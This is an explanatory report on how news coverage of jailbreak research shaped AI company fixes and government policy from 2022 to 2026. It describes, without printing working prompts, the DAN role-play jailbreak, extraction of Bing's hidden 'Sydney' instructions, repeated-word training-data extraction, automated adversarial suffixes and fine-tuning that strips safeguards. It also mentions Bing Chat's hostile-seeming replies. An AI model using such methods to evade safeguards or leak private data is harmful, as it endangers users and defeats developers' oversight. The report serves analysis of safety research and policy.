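# How press coverage of jailbreak research has shaped AI safety policy and the conduct of AI companies, 2022 to 2026

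## What jailbreak research is, and how news coverage could affect policy

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it produces output its maker has tried to block, such as instructions for a weapon. People have looked for jailbreaks since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and newspapers have reported many of their findings. Changes to AI products and new government measures have followed some of those reports. It is harder to tell whether the reports caused them, because companies and governments also hear about jailbreaks directly from researchers and often have other reasons to act.

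### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A language model learns dangerous as well as useful knowledge from the very large body of text it is trained on. Companies therefore use training, filters and monitoring to stop misuse. The press often calls these safeguards "guardrails". The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the common ones. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also monitor conversations and stop harmful answers before the user sees them, often with a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Some developers detect and ban malicious users, and some pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Developers combine these layers so that the failure of one does less damage, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

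Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Many work only for a narrow set of requests, but a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden outputs. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers the institute extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

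Jailbreaking had become harder, though. The AI Security Institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the earlier system, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new attack. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defence without finding a universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. The institute developed a stronger method of attack the following month.

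A model's protection also varies widely by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a government red-team lead described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects, because companies had invested in protecting a few categories. Much of the contradiction in press coverage arises because a company can publish accurate evidence of strong resistance while users post real toxic output from the same model.

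Open-weight models differ because anyone can download their trained parameters and run or alter them. A user can therefore switch off the monitoring and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer cannot repair copies already on other people's computers. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that over 6,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face had been altered in one such way, up from about 600 in 2024.

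The danger of a successful jailbreak depends on the capability gain, which is what the jailbroken model gives an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The AI Security Institute included a similar caution with its own timings, since a model's willingness to answer does not show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

### Who looks for jailbreaks, and how the press hears of them

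Academics usually publish a paper. *Dark LLMs* (2025), by a team from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, describes a universal jailbreak developed from a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. The team found that many leading models were still vulnerable to the original method. It wrote to several companies before publishing, but some did not answer and others replied that such problems fell outside their reward programmes. The technology site Futurism then covered the paper and the companies' poor response.

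Security firms sell products, so a striking finding is also advertising. The firm Mindgard gave one exclusively to Axios, which reported it in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), and the reporter could examine the prompt. The networking company Cisco reported on its own blog that eight open-weight models showed "profound susceptibility" to manipulation. Kelly's article in the trade publication ITPro, *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show 'profound susceptibility'*, repeated Cisco's phrase in its headline.

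Hobbyists tend to post on social media, where journalists find them. The best-known hobbyist, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, published a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days before the company suspended the model. AI companies employ people for red-teaming, which is testing a system by attacking it with the approval of its owner or a government. Much of what those employees find is made public only in the company's own documents, if at all.

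Governments have red teams too. Britain's AI Security Institute has about 100 employees and £360 million in public funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to receive about $10 million in 2026. These figures come from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its reporter watched four of the institute's experts get a chatbot to answer a request about a biological weapon after it had first refused. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. The institute shares its results with the companies and keeps much of its research private.

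Most jailbreaks that become news therefore do so after someone decides to seek publicity, or at least to allow it. Jailbreaks that companies fix quietly are largely missing from the public record, so it is hard to say how companies behave when no reporter is involved.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Communication researchers use two concepts for the influence of news, agenda-setting and framing. Agenda-setting is the idea that coverage influences which issues people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding paper on it in 1972. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) compares the effect to a headlamp, because news directs people's attention to a subject but has less power over what they conclude about it. Framing, which concerns those conclusions, is the choice of which causes, dangers and culprits to present in a news story.

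Editors can report the same jailbreak test accurately under very different headlines. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two withstood every attack and two were broken cheaply. WIRED, which had a reporter watching, ran the story under the headline "It's Frighteningly Easy to Jailbreak Some Frontier AI Models", as reproduced by AInauten. A headline about the two models that withstood the attacks would have been just as accurate.

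News coverage could affect policy through the public. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* that readers are both customers and voters. Customers who read that a chatbot is unsafe may stop using it, which puts pressure on the company, and voters can press governments for rules. Coverage could also influence officials and executives directly, since they read the news themselves.

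The evidence that coverage affects policy through public opinion is mixed. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites research in which media exposure influenced which regulatory issues people thought deserved priority. A study in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that people who understood AI less well were more susceptible to negative framing, though this association doesn't establish causation. Bennett and Iyengar argued in 2008 that audiences had scattered over so many channels that traditional media might have little agenda-setting power left. Shehata and Strömbäck later found in Sweden that people did come to regard heavily covered issues as more important over time. They found no such effect for issues that received little coverage, and jailbreaks may well be one of those outside a few weeks of heavy coverage.

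Politicians also influence the press and voters. Bruinsma and colleagues cite British research that found politicians and the agenda-setting press influence each other, and an older Swedish finding that voters followed their parties' representatives on computers and robotics, not the reverse. If that holds for AI, a burst of stories may be a sign that politicians have already taken up the subject.

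Three frames recur in stories about jailbreaks. The sensational frame is that anyone can do it. Landymore used it in a Futurism article about the Ben-Gurion paper, *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, and the rest of the headline accused the companies of not caring. In this frame, a negligent company is at fault and regulation is the natural remedy. The frame had a fair basis in that case, because a months-old public method still worked. It fits badly when a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours and a new technique.

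In the dismissive frame, a jailbreak is a trick that changes nothing. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* is a mild example. It reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch, and that the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The objection can be sound, because a model may produce text that looks forbidden but is of no use to anyone. But it often comes from the company whose product is in question. The AI Security Institute also found that jailbroken answers keep most of their accuracy, which is evidence against applying the objection as a general rule.

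In the remaining frame, open models are to blame. Vicens's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* appeared in Reuters in January 2026, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* followed in October. Such stories treat the decision to release the parameters as the problem, which suggests limiting release or use as the remedy. The technical basis is solid, but these stories tend to leave out that the AI Security Institute broke some closed systems about as quickly as open-weight ones.

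### What studies of AI news have measured

Several research groups have measured press coverage of AI. For the paper *Global Perspectives*, Allaham and colleagues gathered English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Most were inaccessible because of paywalls or dead links, which left 42,853. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the articles that reported harm from AI, 16,312 in all, and to sort the harms into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

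Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Content safety risks appeared in 8.3% and existential risks in 7.2%. Content safety is the nearest match for jailbreak stories because it includes information about chemical and biological weapons, but it also covers child abuse material, harassment and fake nude images. GPT-4o's sorting was also rough. It scored 0.60 against human coders on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers kept only the six categories in which it caught at least 70% of the relevant cases.

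Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos repeated the exercise with a different list of risks in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They analysed 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and this time GPT-4o scored 0.90. The share of articles in the category "malicious actors and misuse" ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. These figures are higher than the earlier 8.3% because the new category is wider and includes disinformation, cyberattacks and targeted manipulation. Both studies cover the same period, so the increase does not mean that reporters had grown more worried about misuse.

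Within the United States, coverage of misuse clearly varied with outlets' politics. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets, based on roughly 460 articles, and 36.2% from left-leaning ones, both higher than in outlets nearer the centre. These shares don't measure concern about jailbreaks. The right-leaning examples are about governments using AI to "push a leftist agenda", and the left-leaning ones are about AI that spreads extremist content. Only a very few left-leaning articles mentioned advice to terrorists on biological weapons. A complaint that ChatGPT had "crude guardrails that can be easily broken" was counted under system failures instead. Because jailbreak stories are spread across categories, readers can't work out their number from the published shares.

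Bruinsma and colleagues studied who writes opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers. They found 318 articles from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, of which 74 were actually about it. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, while company and academic writers wrote the other 4 together. (The paper's breakdown by type of risk includes only 12 articles by politicians, but this does not change the ranking.) No politician made long-term risk a central argument. The researchers concluded that an academic elite was leading the debate and that the important policy decisions were coming from the European Union. The sample is small and covers only opinion pieces from one country, so it does not show who shapes ordinary news.

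None of these studies measures the effect of jailbreak stories on policy. Allaham and colleagues counted subjects, Bruinsma and colleagues counted authors, and neither group examined what governments or companies did afterwards.

### Four checks on cause and effect

Without such a measurement, the evidence has to come from individual coverage cycles, each made up of a finding, the burst of reporting on it, and the company and government responses that follow. Four checks help distinguish responses that the coverage caused from those that merely came after it.

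Press coverage can only have caused a response that came after it. A company may have repaired a flaw before the first article appeared, because many researchers warn the company first, and companies that receive the AI Security Institute's results try to fix the problems and report back. For legislation, the relevant date is that of the first draft, which may be years before the final vote. Even when the response came after the coverage, the timing alone is weak evidence that the coverage caused it.

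Citations in an official's or company's response can help show whether press coverage influenced it. A minister who names a newspaper story gives direct evidence of the story's influence. A citation of the research paper is weaker evidence of press influence, because the minister's staff may have found the paper without reading any news coverage. The lack of a citation is inconclusive, because a company may not want to admit that it acted because of an embarrassing article.

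Checking whether similar findings with less coverage got a weaker response comes closest to an experiment, but suitable pairs are rare. 0DIN, a firm that rewards people for reporting AI flaws, offered one in June 2026, when it wrote that it already held 11 working jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 while a single jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator drew the headlines. The comparison is useful only if 0DIN's findings were about as serious as Pliny's, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in presenting them that way.

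AI policy can also have causes other than press coverage of jailbreaks. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models. A month earlier Anthropic had kept a model called Mythos from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Officials who worried about that ability had a reason to want vetting whether or not anyone had published a jailbreak. Policy debates can also lead to press coverage. A study by Xian and colleagues, cited by Bruinsma and colleagues, found that news about generative AI increased around policy debates as well as technical breakthroughs.

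## Chatbot tricks become news and companies respond within days, 2022 to 2023

Three findings about chatbots went through a full cycle of press coverage in the year after ChatGPT's release. In each case, the company changed its product either before the main articles appeared or within days of them. Most of the changes were narrow, and only one looks like a response to the press.

### DAN

In December 2022 a 22-year-old college student posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character free of OpenAI's rules. As DAN, the chatbot offered opinions on Hitler and blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's killing. The post rose to the top of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT but attracted little notice elsewhere. Within days the prompt stopped working for some users, who suspected that OpenAI had intervened, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's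 evil twin, DAN* (2023). OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, had told the newspaper in December that the company was updating the model every week.

Reddit users reworded the prompt whenever it failed and gave each version a number. DAN 5.0 appeared on 4 February 2023 and went viral, and two more versions followed on 7 February. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* reported that OpenAI seemed to have added filters by then. When Vice's reporter tried the prompt, ChatGPT still agreed to play DAN but refused some requests "even as DAN", apparently because the filters blocked certain answers but not the role-play itself.

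OpenAI declined to comment to either outlet, and the Post noted that the company rarely discussed how it dealt with particular loopholes. The evidence for its patches therefore comes from people who noticed that a prompt had stopped working. That evidence is imperfect because a chatbot can refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

Some of the coverage was sensational. Kotaku Australia's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* (2023) treated DAN as proof that OpenAI's early success at moderation had been an illusion. Vice's article also covered a political dispute. The creator of DAN 6.0 said he wanted to expose ChatGPT's "sociopolitical biases", and right-wing influencers were calling the chatbot "woke". These users objected to the safeguards themselves and wanted fewer of them, so a patch could not have satisfied everyone who was complaining about DAN.

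OpenAI seems to have acted within days in December, before the press had taken any interest, and again in February. The February filters were also in place before *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) covered DAN for Business Insider on 12 February, and before the Post's article. News coverage probably made little difference to the patches, since OpenAI could read Reddit as easily as reporters could.

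The patches did not end jailbreaking. On 8 April, Rachel Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* that people were still getting around ChatGPT's restrictions for fun. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face had already told Vice that safety measures added after training are "inherently limited", because a model trained on toxic text will tend to leak it.

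### Bing Chat and "Sydney"

In the same week that DAN went viral, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine built on the technology underlying ChatGPT. Kevin Liu, a 21-year-old start-up founder, soon got the chatbot to reveal Microsoft's hidden instructions, which included its internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing the instructions. Liu posted the exchange on Twitter. Marvin von Hagen, a student, then obtained the instructions by a different method, which made a hoax less likely.

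By Friday 10 February, Bing Chat had apparently stopped revealing the instructions, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's Bing Chat AI Provides Prompt Secrets Following Simple Hack* (2023). Microsoft declined to comment to The Washington Post. On 14 February, at least four days after the apparent fix, a spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that the leaked text was genuine, according to an Ars Technica article preserved by the AI Incident Database.

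Much more attention went to long conversations in which Bing Chat produced messages that read as angry, frightened or confused. The chatbot described itself as "betrayed and angry" after learning that a user was a Washington Post journalist. These conversations stretch the definition of a jailbreak, since some users were only chatting, but Microsoft acknowledged that users could provoke the chatbot into answers outside its intended style.

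On the night of Wednesday 15 February, Microsoft published a review of Bing's first week, in which it blamed problems on chats of 15 or more questions. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published his account of a conversation with Sydney the following morning, as GeekWire reported that day. Roose wrote that the exchange disturbed him so much he could not sleep. Early on Friday 17 February, Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that Microsoft was considering limits on the chatbot. Later that day, the company capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply.

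In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft attributed the cap to user feedback and to very long sessions confusing the model. It added that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The notice did not mention the press, but reporters made the connection. Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* placed the decision days after stories about potentially dangerous answers, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked it to a "flurry of incidents" involving researchers and journalists.

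Microsoft published its diagnosis the night before Roose's column appeared, so the column can't have been its source. The company may still have known about the column, because newspapers normally ask for comment before they publish. Other unsettling accounts were also already in print. The finding can't be separated from the coverage in this case, because journalists had produced some of the best-known conversations themselves.

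Microsoft capped Bing Chat conversations at five questions, although it had identified 15 as the point where trouble tended to begin. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported that the company raised the limit the following Tuesday to six turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft later allowed 15 turns per session, and from 25 March it allowed 20, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The limit therefore exceeded Microsoft's own 15-question threshold about five weeks after the first cap.

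If the company had based the limit only on its own diagnosis, it would probably have started nearer to 15. The cap was severe and was loosened after four days, so it looks like an attempt to stop a run of bad stories while engineers worked on the product. It could also have been ordinary caution about a product less than two weeks old. The company would likely have limited length anyway, but press coverage probably led it to set a stricter limit sooner.

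The cap made the publicised behaviour rarer by preventing the long conversations in which it occurred. It did not change how the model behaved in such conversations, and it offered little protection against short attacks like Liu's. Microsoft may have improved the model before it raised the limits, but the limits are not evidence that it did.

### The training-data finding

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team mainly from Google DeepMind, found that ChatGPT would eventually reproduce such text, including people's contact details, if a user asked it to repeat one word forever. They recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200 (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). Their attack defeated the safeguard provided by ChatGPT's training as a chat assistant, which had made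 the model look much more private than it was.

The team followed the security industry's practice of coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of a flawed product first and allowing an agreed time for repair before publishing. According to its blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, and the team matched some of the output to a public collection of training text on 31 July. It sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November. Other people had come across the same behaviour in early August and discussed it publicly, without realising that the text was training data. AI companies and researchers later argued over rules for reporting such flaws.

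404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* brought the paper to a wider audience. ChatGPT refused when the outlet tried the technique, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The refusal suggests that OpenAI, which had known of the flaw for three months, had acted before the story ran. In *Bye Bye Bye*, the security engineers Breitenbach and Wood (2024) are inconsistent about the date, writing in one place that OpenAI introduced its filter after the paper appeared and in another that the filter was operating by then. 404 Media's failed attempt supports the earlier date, at least for the public chatbot.

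A few days later, 404 Media's second story, *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'*, reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as a violation of its terms of service and content policy. Other outlets repeated the test. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* reported a warning that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service". The terms restricted automated data extraction but did not explicitly forbid asking for repeated words. Business Insider's *ChatGPT will no longer comply* (2023) noted on 4 December that the usage policies dated from 23 March, months before the discovery.

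OpenAI had therefore changed how the chatbot responded to such requests. There is no sign that it had written a new rule, though readers could easily have concluded that from the headline. The warning was reported after the first wave of stories, so it might have been a reaction to them, but it could equally have been part of the filter OpenAI had already built.

The blog post explains why such a filter was a limited fix. It distinguishes a vulnerability, the underlying flaw, from an exploit, one way of using that flaw. Blocking requests for endless repetition stops the exploit, but the model still holds the memorised text, and another technique might extract it.

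Breitenbach and Wood, who worked for the file-storage company Dropbox, showed in January 2024 that a variation on the attack still extracted training data from GPT-3.5 and from the more advanced GPT-4, which the original paper had not tested. They reported it privately to OpenAI on 24 January, and OpenAI had blocked it by 29 January. Dropbox published its account on 19 March, with OpenAI's agreement.

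OpenAI fixed a closely related flaw within five days of a private report, without a news story pressing it to act. The two findings are not fully independent, because OpenAI already had a filter to extend and the attention of the previous November had given it good reason to take such reports seriously. Publicity for the first finding may have helped the second get a quick response.

The general weakness remained after both repairs. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) confirmed that OpenAI had patched the particular attack. But with a second method, which used the company's service for customising models, they still recovered training text in more than 23% of attempts.

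Much of the coverage presented the finding as a matter of privacy and consent. 404 Media called it a reminder that OpenAI had built its business on other people's work, often without permission or payment. Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications* quoted policy adviser Justin Sherman, who criticised the idea that companies may freely collect whatever is publicly available. Filtering one kind of request does not address these complaints, because resolving them would require companies to change how they gather data.

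### Why companies responded faster than governments

OpenAI and Microsoft ran their chatbots on computers they controlled, so they could change the product for every user at once without anyone's permission. OpenAI was releasing updates weekly, and Microsoft mentioned daily releases in its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. A government has to find or create a legal power, consult those affected and write a rule that will still make sense for the next product, which takes longer than many versions of DAN lasted.

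The Washington Post noted that Microsoft and Meta had shut down their earlier chatbots, Tay and Galactica, after the chatbots' answers made headlines. Google's share price had just fallen because its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an announcement. These examples gave executives launching a rival product that month a clear incentive to remove embarrassing answers quickly. The same incentive favours shallow repairs, because a screenshot shows one bad answer, which the company can block without understanding its cause.

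Internal monitoring could have led to many of the same changes, and it plausibly explains at least part of the response to DAN and to Bing's long chats. OpenAI said it released products early partly to learn how people used and abused them, and Microsoft clearly had detailed figures on conversation length.

It works less well for the training-data flaw. The researchers estimated that people had spent over a billion hours with ChatGPT, yet as far as they knew nobody had noticed how much training data it could emit. OpenAI's own checks had apparently missed the flaw too, or had not led to a fix. Outsiders did make the difference, but they did so by privately emailing the company three months before any newspaper was involved.

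### The DEF CON contest

The US government's most visible involvement with jailbreaks in 2023 was the White House's support for a red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. On the weekend of 12 August, visitors attacked models supplied by eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 165,000 messages, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

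Two weeks earlier, Cade Metz (2023) had reported in The New York Times on a Carnegie Mellon paper about defeating the safeguards of leading chatbots. The story probably did not prompt the contest, since an event with eight developers and a shared testing platform takes more than two weeks to arrange.

Reporters focused on what participants got the models to produce. Michigan Public (2023) described a participant who obtained detailed advice on secretly tracking a person. It also quoted one of the organisers, Rumman Chowdhury, who called language models "fickle" and "unreliable". CyberScoop, a computer security publication, reported "wide gaps" in the models' safety systems but also said that a red-teaming industry would be hard to build.

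Officials did not depend on these articles, because the organisers gave the contest's data to the Congressional AI Caucus and to the White House's science and technology office, according to *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023). Alan Mislove, an assistant director at that office, published the administration's own account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, on 29 August. Mislove called the event the first public assessment of its kind and presented it as part of President Biden's policy of managing AI's risks.

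The organisers' full report came out in 2024, long after most of the coverage. It described many ways the chatbots had gone wrong in the contest, which ranged from political misinformation and demographic bias to claims of sentience. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, the report did not claim to settle how common such failures were. It was also not always obvious that an odd answer was a failure, since a chatbot that writes something false on request may be working as designed.

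DEF CON held a second contest in August 2024. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's CSET, described the contest as "less flashy and more procedural". It simulated a realistic model evaluation, whereas the first had centred on prompts anyone could try.

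## The Carnegie Mellon paper and the dispute over open models, 2023 to 2024

Unlike DAN and Sydney, the Carnegie Mellon paper that The New York Times covered two weeks before DEF CON raised the question of whether companies should let anyone download their models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, showed that attacks found automatically on open models also worked on closed ones. Over the next twelve months, the American and British governments published several documents about jailbreaks or open models. There is little sign that press coverage of the paper influenced these documents. Officials had started some of the work before the paper appeared, and for the rest they drew on other research or public consultation.

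### What the paper found

The team had not planned to attack commercial products. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, it was discussing a successful attack on Meta's open chatbot when Wang decided to try it on ChatGPT, and the researchers were surprised when it worked. Earlier jailbreaks had taken people a lot of effort to write, and companies could often block them one at a time. A computer could produce the new ones in almost any quantity, so blocking the published examples would not stop the rest.

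The team put 388 forbidden requests to five closed models. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack is judged to have worked, varied widely among the models.

| Model | Maker | Success rate without an attack | Success rate with the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 46.9% |
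| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of several attacks worked on it. The best single short attack reached only 47.4% on GPT-3.5. The paper also reports its results inconsistently. Its text gives higher figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and these appeared in the press.

Claude 2 complied with about one request in fifty, while GPT-4 complied with nearly half. The researchers offered two explanations. They had developed the attacks partly on Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers, so the attacks were likely to suit OpenAI's models best. Anthropic's chat website also seemed to have a filter that stopped some requests before they reached the model. The researchers doubted that such a filter would hold for long, because similar defences had failed in image recognition. With some manual help, they also got harmful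 output from Claude 2. But they acknowledged that newer models had generally resisted better than older ones, which counted somewhat against their prediction that attackers would keep winning.

Claude 2 did much worse against a different attack. Scientific American reported on a later study in which a chatbot helped write jailbreaks for other chatbots, which worked 61% of the time on Claude 2 and 42.5% of the time on GPT-4. Claude 2's low figure in July was therefore a valid result for one family of attacks, but poor evidence that the model was hard to jailbreak in general.

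### How the press reported it

In The New York Times, Metz wrote that the researchers had shown how "anyone" could get around safety measures and obtain nearly unlimited harmful information from "any of the leading chatbots". His claim goes further than the paper's in several ways.

The Times printed an example that anyone could copy for as long as it worked. Making new examples was harder because it took programming skill, computing power and an open model. The researchers estimated that "any dedicated team" could have discovered the techniques. They called the method straightforward and put their code online, which made it accessible to many programmers, but still to far fewer people than read the Times.

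The phrase "any of the leading chatbots" is defensible only because the team got some harmful output from every chatbot it attacked. The Times listed Claude among the systems whose guardrails the method could bypass but gave no success rates, so its readers could not have known that one of the models had refused almost every harmful request.

Some coverage also changed what "unlimited" described. On the paper's website, Zou, Wang and colleagues wrote of a "virtually unlimited number" of attacks. The Times instead described the harmful information as nearly unlimited, and TechTarget's *Researchers bust ChatGPT guardrails, question gen AI safety* used much the same wording. Fast Company Middle East kept the original sense but described a formula for jailbreaking "essentially the entire class" of large language models at once, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 2.1%.

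Some readers did see the attack's success rates. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* gave the rates for four models and called Claude 2 surprisingly robust. It misread the rates slightly, saying that an attack that worked on the open models would carry over to GPT-3.5 87.9% of the time. The figure was closer to the share of requests that at least one of several attacks could unlock. The security expert Bruce Schneier added a news report with the same rates to a blog post, *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023). Carnegie Mellon's announcement mentioned "a high success rate" but gave no figures, so a reporter who relied on it would have missed the differences between models.

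The Times and the university also emphasized different dangers. The newspaper worried mainly that chatbots could flood the internet with false and dangerous information. In the university's announcement, Fredrikson said that the direct harm from a chatbot's objectionable answers "may not be especially severe" for the time being. He was more concerned that attackers might hijack future systems that act without human supervision. The researchers also wrote in the paper that publication would add little harm at first, since people were already sharing jailbreaks widely. WIRED stressed the lack of a remedy in its 1 August headline, "No One Knows How to Stop It". The Times made the same point, which the researchers supported. Inside its print edition, the Times ran a blunter headline, reporting that researchers had found AI "Is Easy to Jailbreak".

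Metz quoted two experts from outside the team. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer". Aviv Ovadya of Harvard, who had helped to test ChatGPT's underlying technology before its release, said that it showed how brittle the defences were. Neither discussed whether a jailbroken chatbot would help people do anything they couldn't already do with a search engine. Jha also said that legislation could follow if researchers kept finding such flaws, but Metz quoted no official who was considering such a law.

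### Notice to the companies

According to the Times, the researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods "earlier in the week". The paper came out on a Thursday, so the companies had at most a few days' notice. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, whom the paper's website lists as additional authors, also belonged to the team that gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with the training-data flaw later that year. A long delay would have been less useful in July, because nobody knew how to fix the underlying weakness.

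All three companies responded in the Times, but none announced a specific change. Anthropic said it was researching ways to block such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers for the disclosure, and Google said it would keep improving Bard's guardrails.

The companies made some quick repairs. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that provided computing power for the research and employed Wang, reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17* that the researchers had also informed Meta and that the companies had taken "preliminary measures". Popular Science wrote the week after publication that many of the specific examples no longer worked.

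The paper had predicted this, and it gave the private warning as the reason. The warning and the news stories came within days of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which mattered more. The companies would probably have blocked the examples anyway, because it took little work and they already had the details, but the printing of a working example in a national newspaper may well have made it more urgent. Either way, the fix was as narrow as the ones that followed DAN, and the companies had no general defence.

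### How the story became one about open models

The Times brought up open models early in its article. The fourth paragraph said that disagreements among AI companies were creating "an increasingly unpredictable environment", and the fifth said that the method came from open systems. The article then discussed Meta, which had recently let people download its models and use them as they wished. Critics in "some tech circles" feared that powerful AI would spread with little control. Meta replied that openness sped up progress and helped people understand the risks, and supporters of open software said that tight control by a few companies stifled competition. The Times named none of the critics or supporters. It predicted that the Carnegie Mellon paper would make the dispute more contentious.

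The researchers had used open models to break closed ones, so this was a reasonable subject to raise. But in the paper's conclusion they asked for better defences, and in its ethics statement they asked whether there were situations in which nobody should use language models. They did not propose limits on the release of open models in either section.

The Center for AI Safety was more direct than the paper or the Times. In its newsletter, it described the attack as "another risk enabled by Meta's open source model" and warned that one open model could endanger many other systems. It named Llama 2, which Meta had released nine days before the paper.

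Llama 2 was wrongly blamed for the attacks on closed chatbots. The researchers did break Llama 2, but they developed the attacks they tested on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude using Vicuna and Guanaco. Academics had built both models on Meta's earlier LLaMA model, which had leaked online that spring. The main result would have been the same if Meta had kept Llama 2 private.

Four days after the paper's release, Schneier worried that people would use the paper to argue against open-source AI, and called this "a terrible argument". In his view, what researchers learn from inspecting open systems is essential for protecting closed ones.

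### Further training can strip safeguards

In October 2023 another paper made the difference between open and closed models look smaller. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM, examined what happens when someone trains a finished model further on their own examples. Anyone could do this to Llama 2 after downloading it. OpenAI also sold fine-tuning as a service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, without giving customers access to the model's parameters.

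Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20, was enough to break its safeguards. Harmless, commonly used training examples also weakened the safeguards, though less. A business trying to improve its customer-service chatbot could therefore weaken the chatbot's safeguards by accident.

Tech Newsday's *Fine-tuning can bypass AI safety guardrails, researchers* (2023) reported the finding on 13 October and led with the danger from attackers. The attack's low price and the small number of examples it needed made an easy news story. The accidental weakening of guardrails was arguably more important for ordinary companies, and the researchers had put it in their paper's title, which ends "Even When Users Do Not Intend To!"

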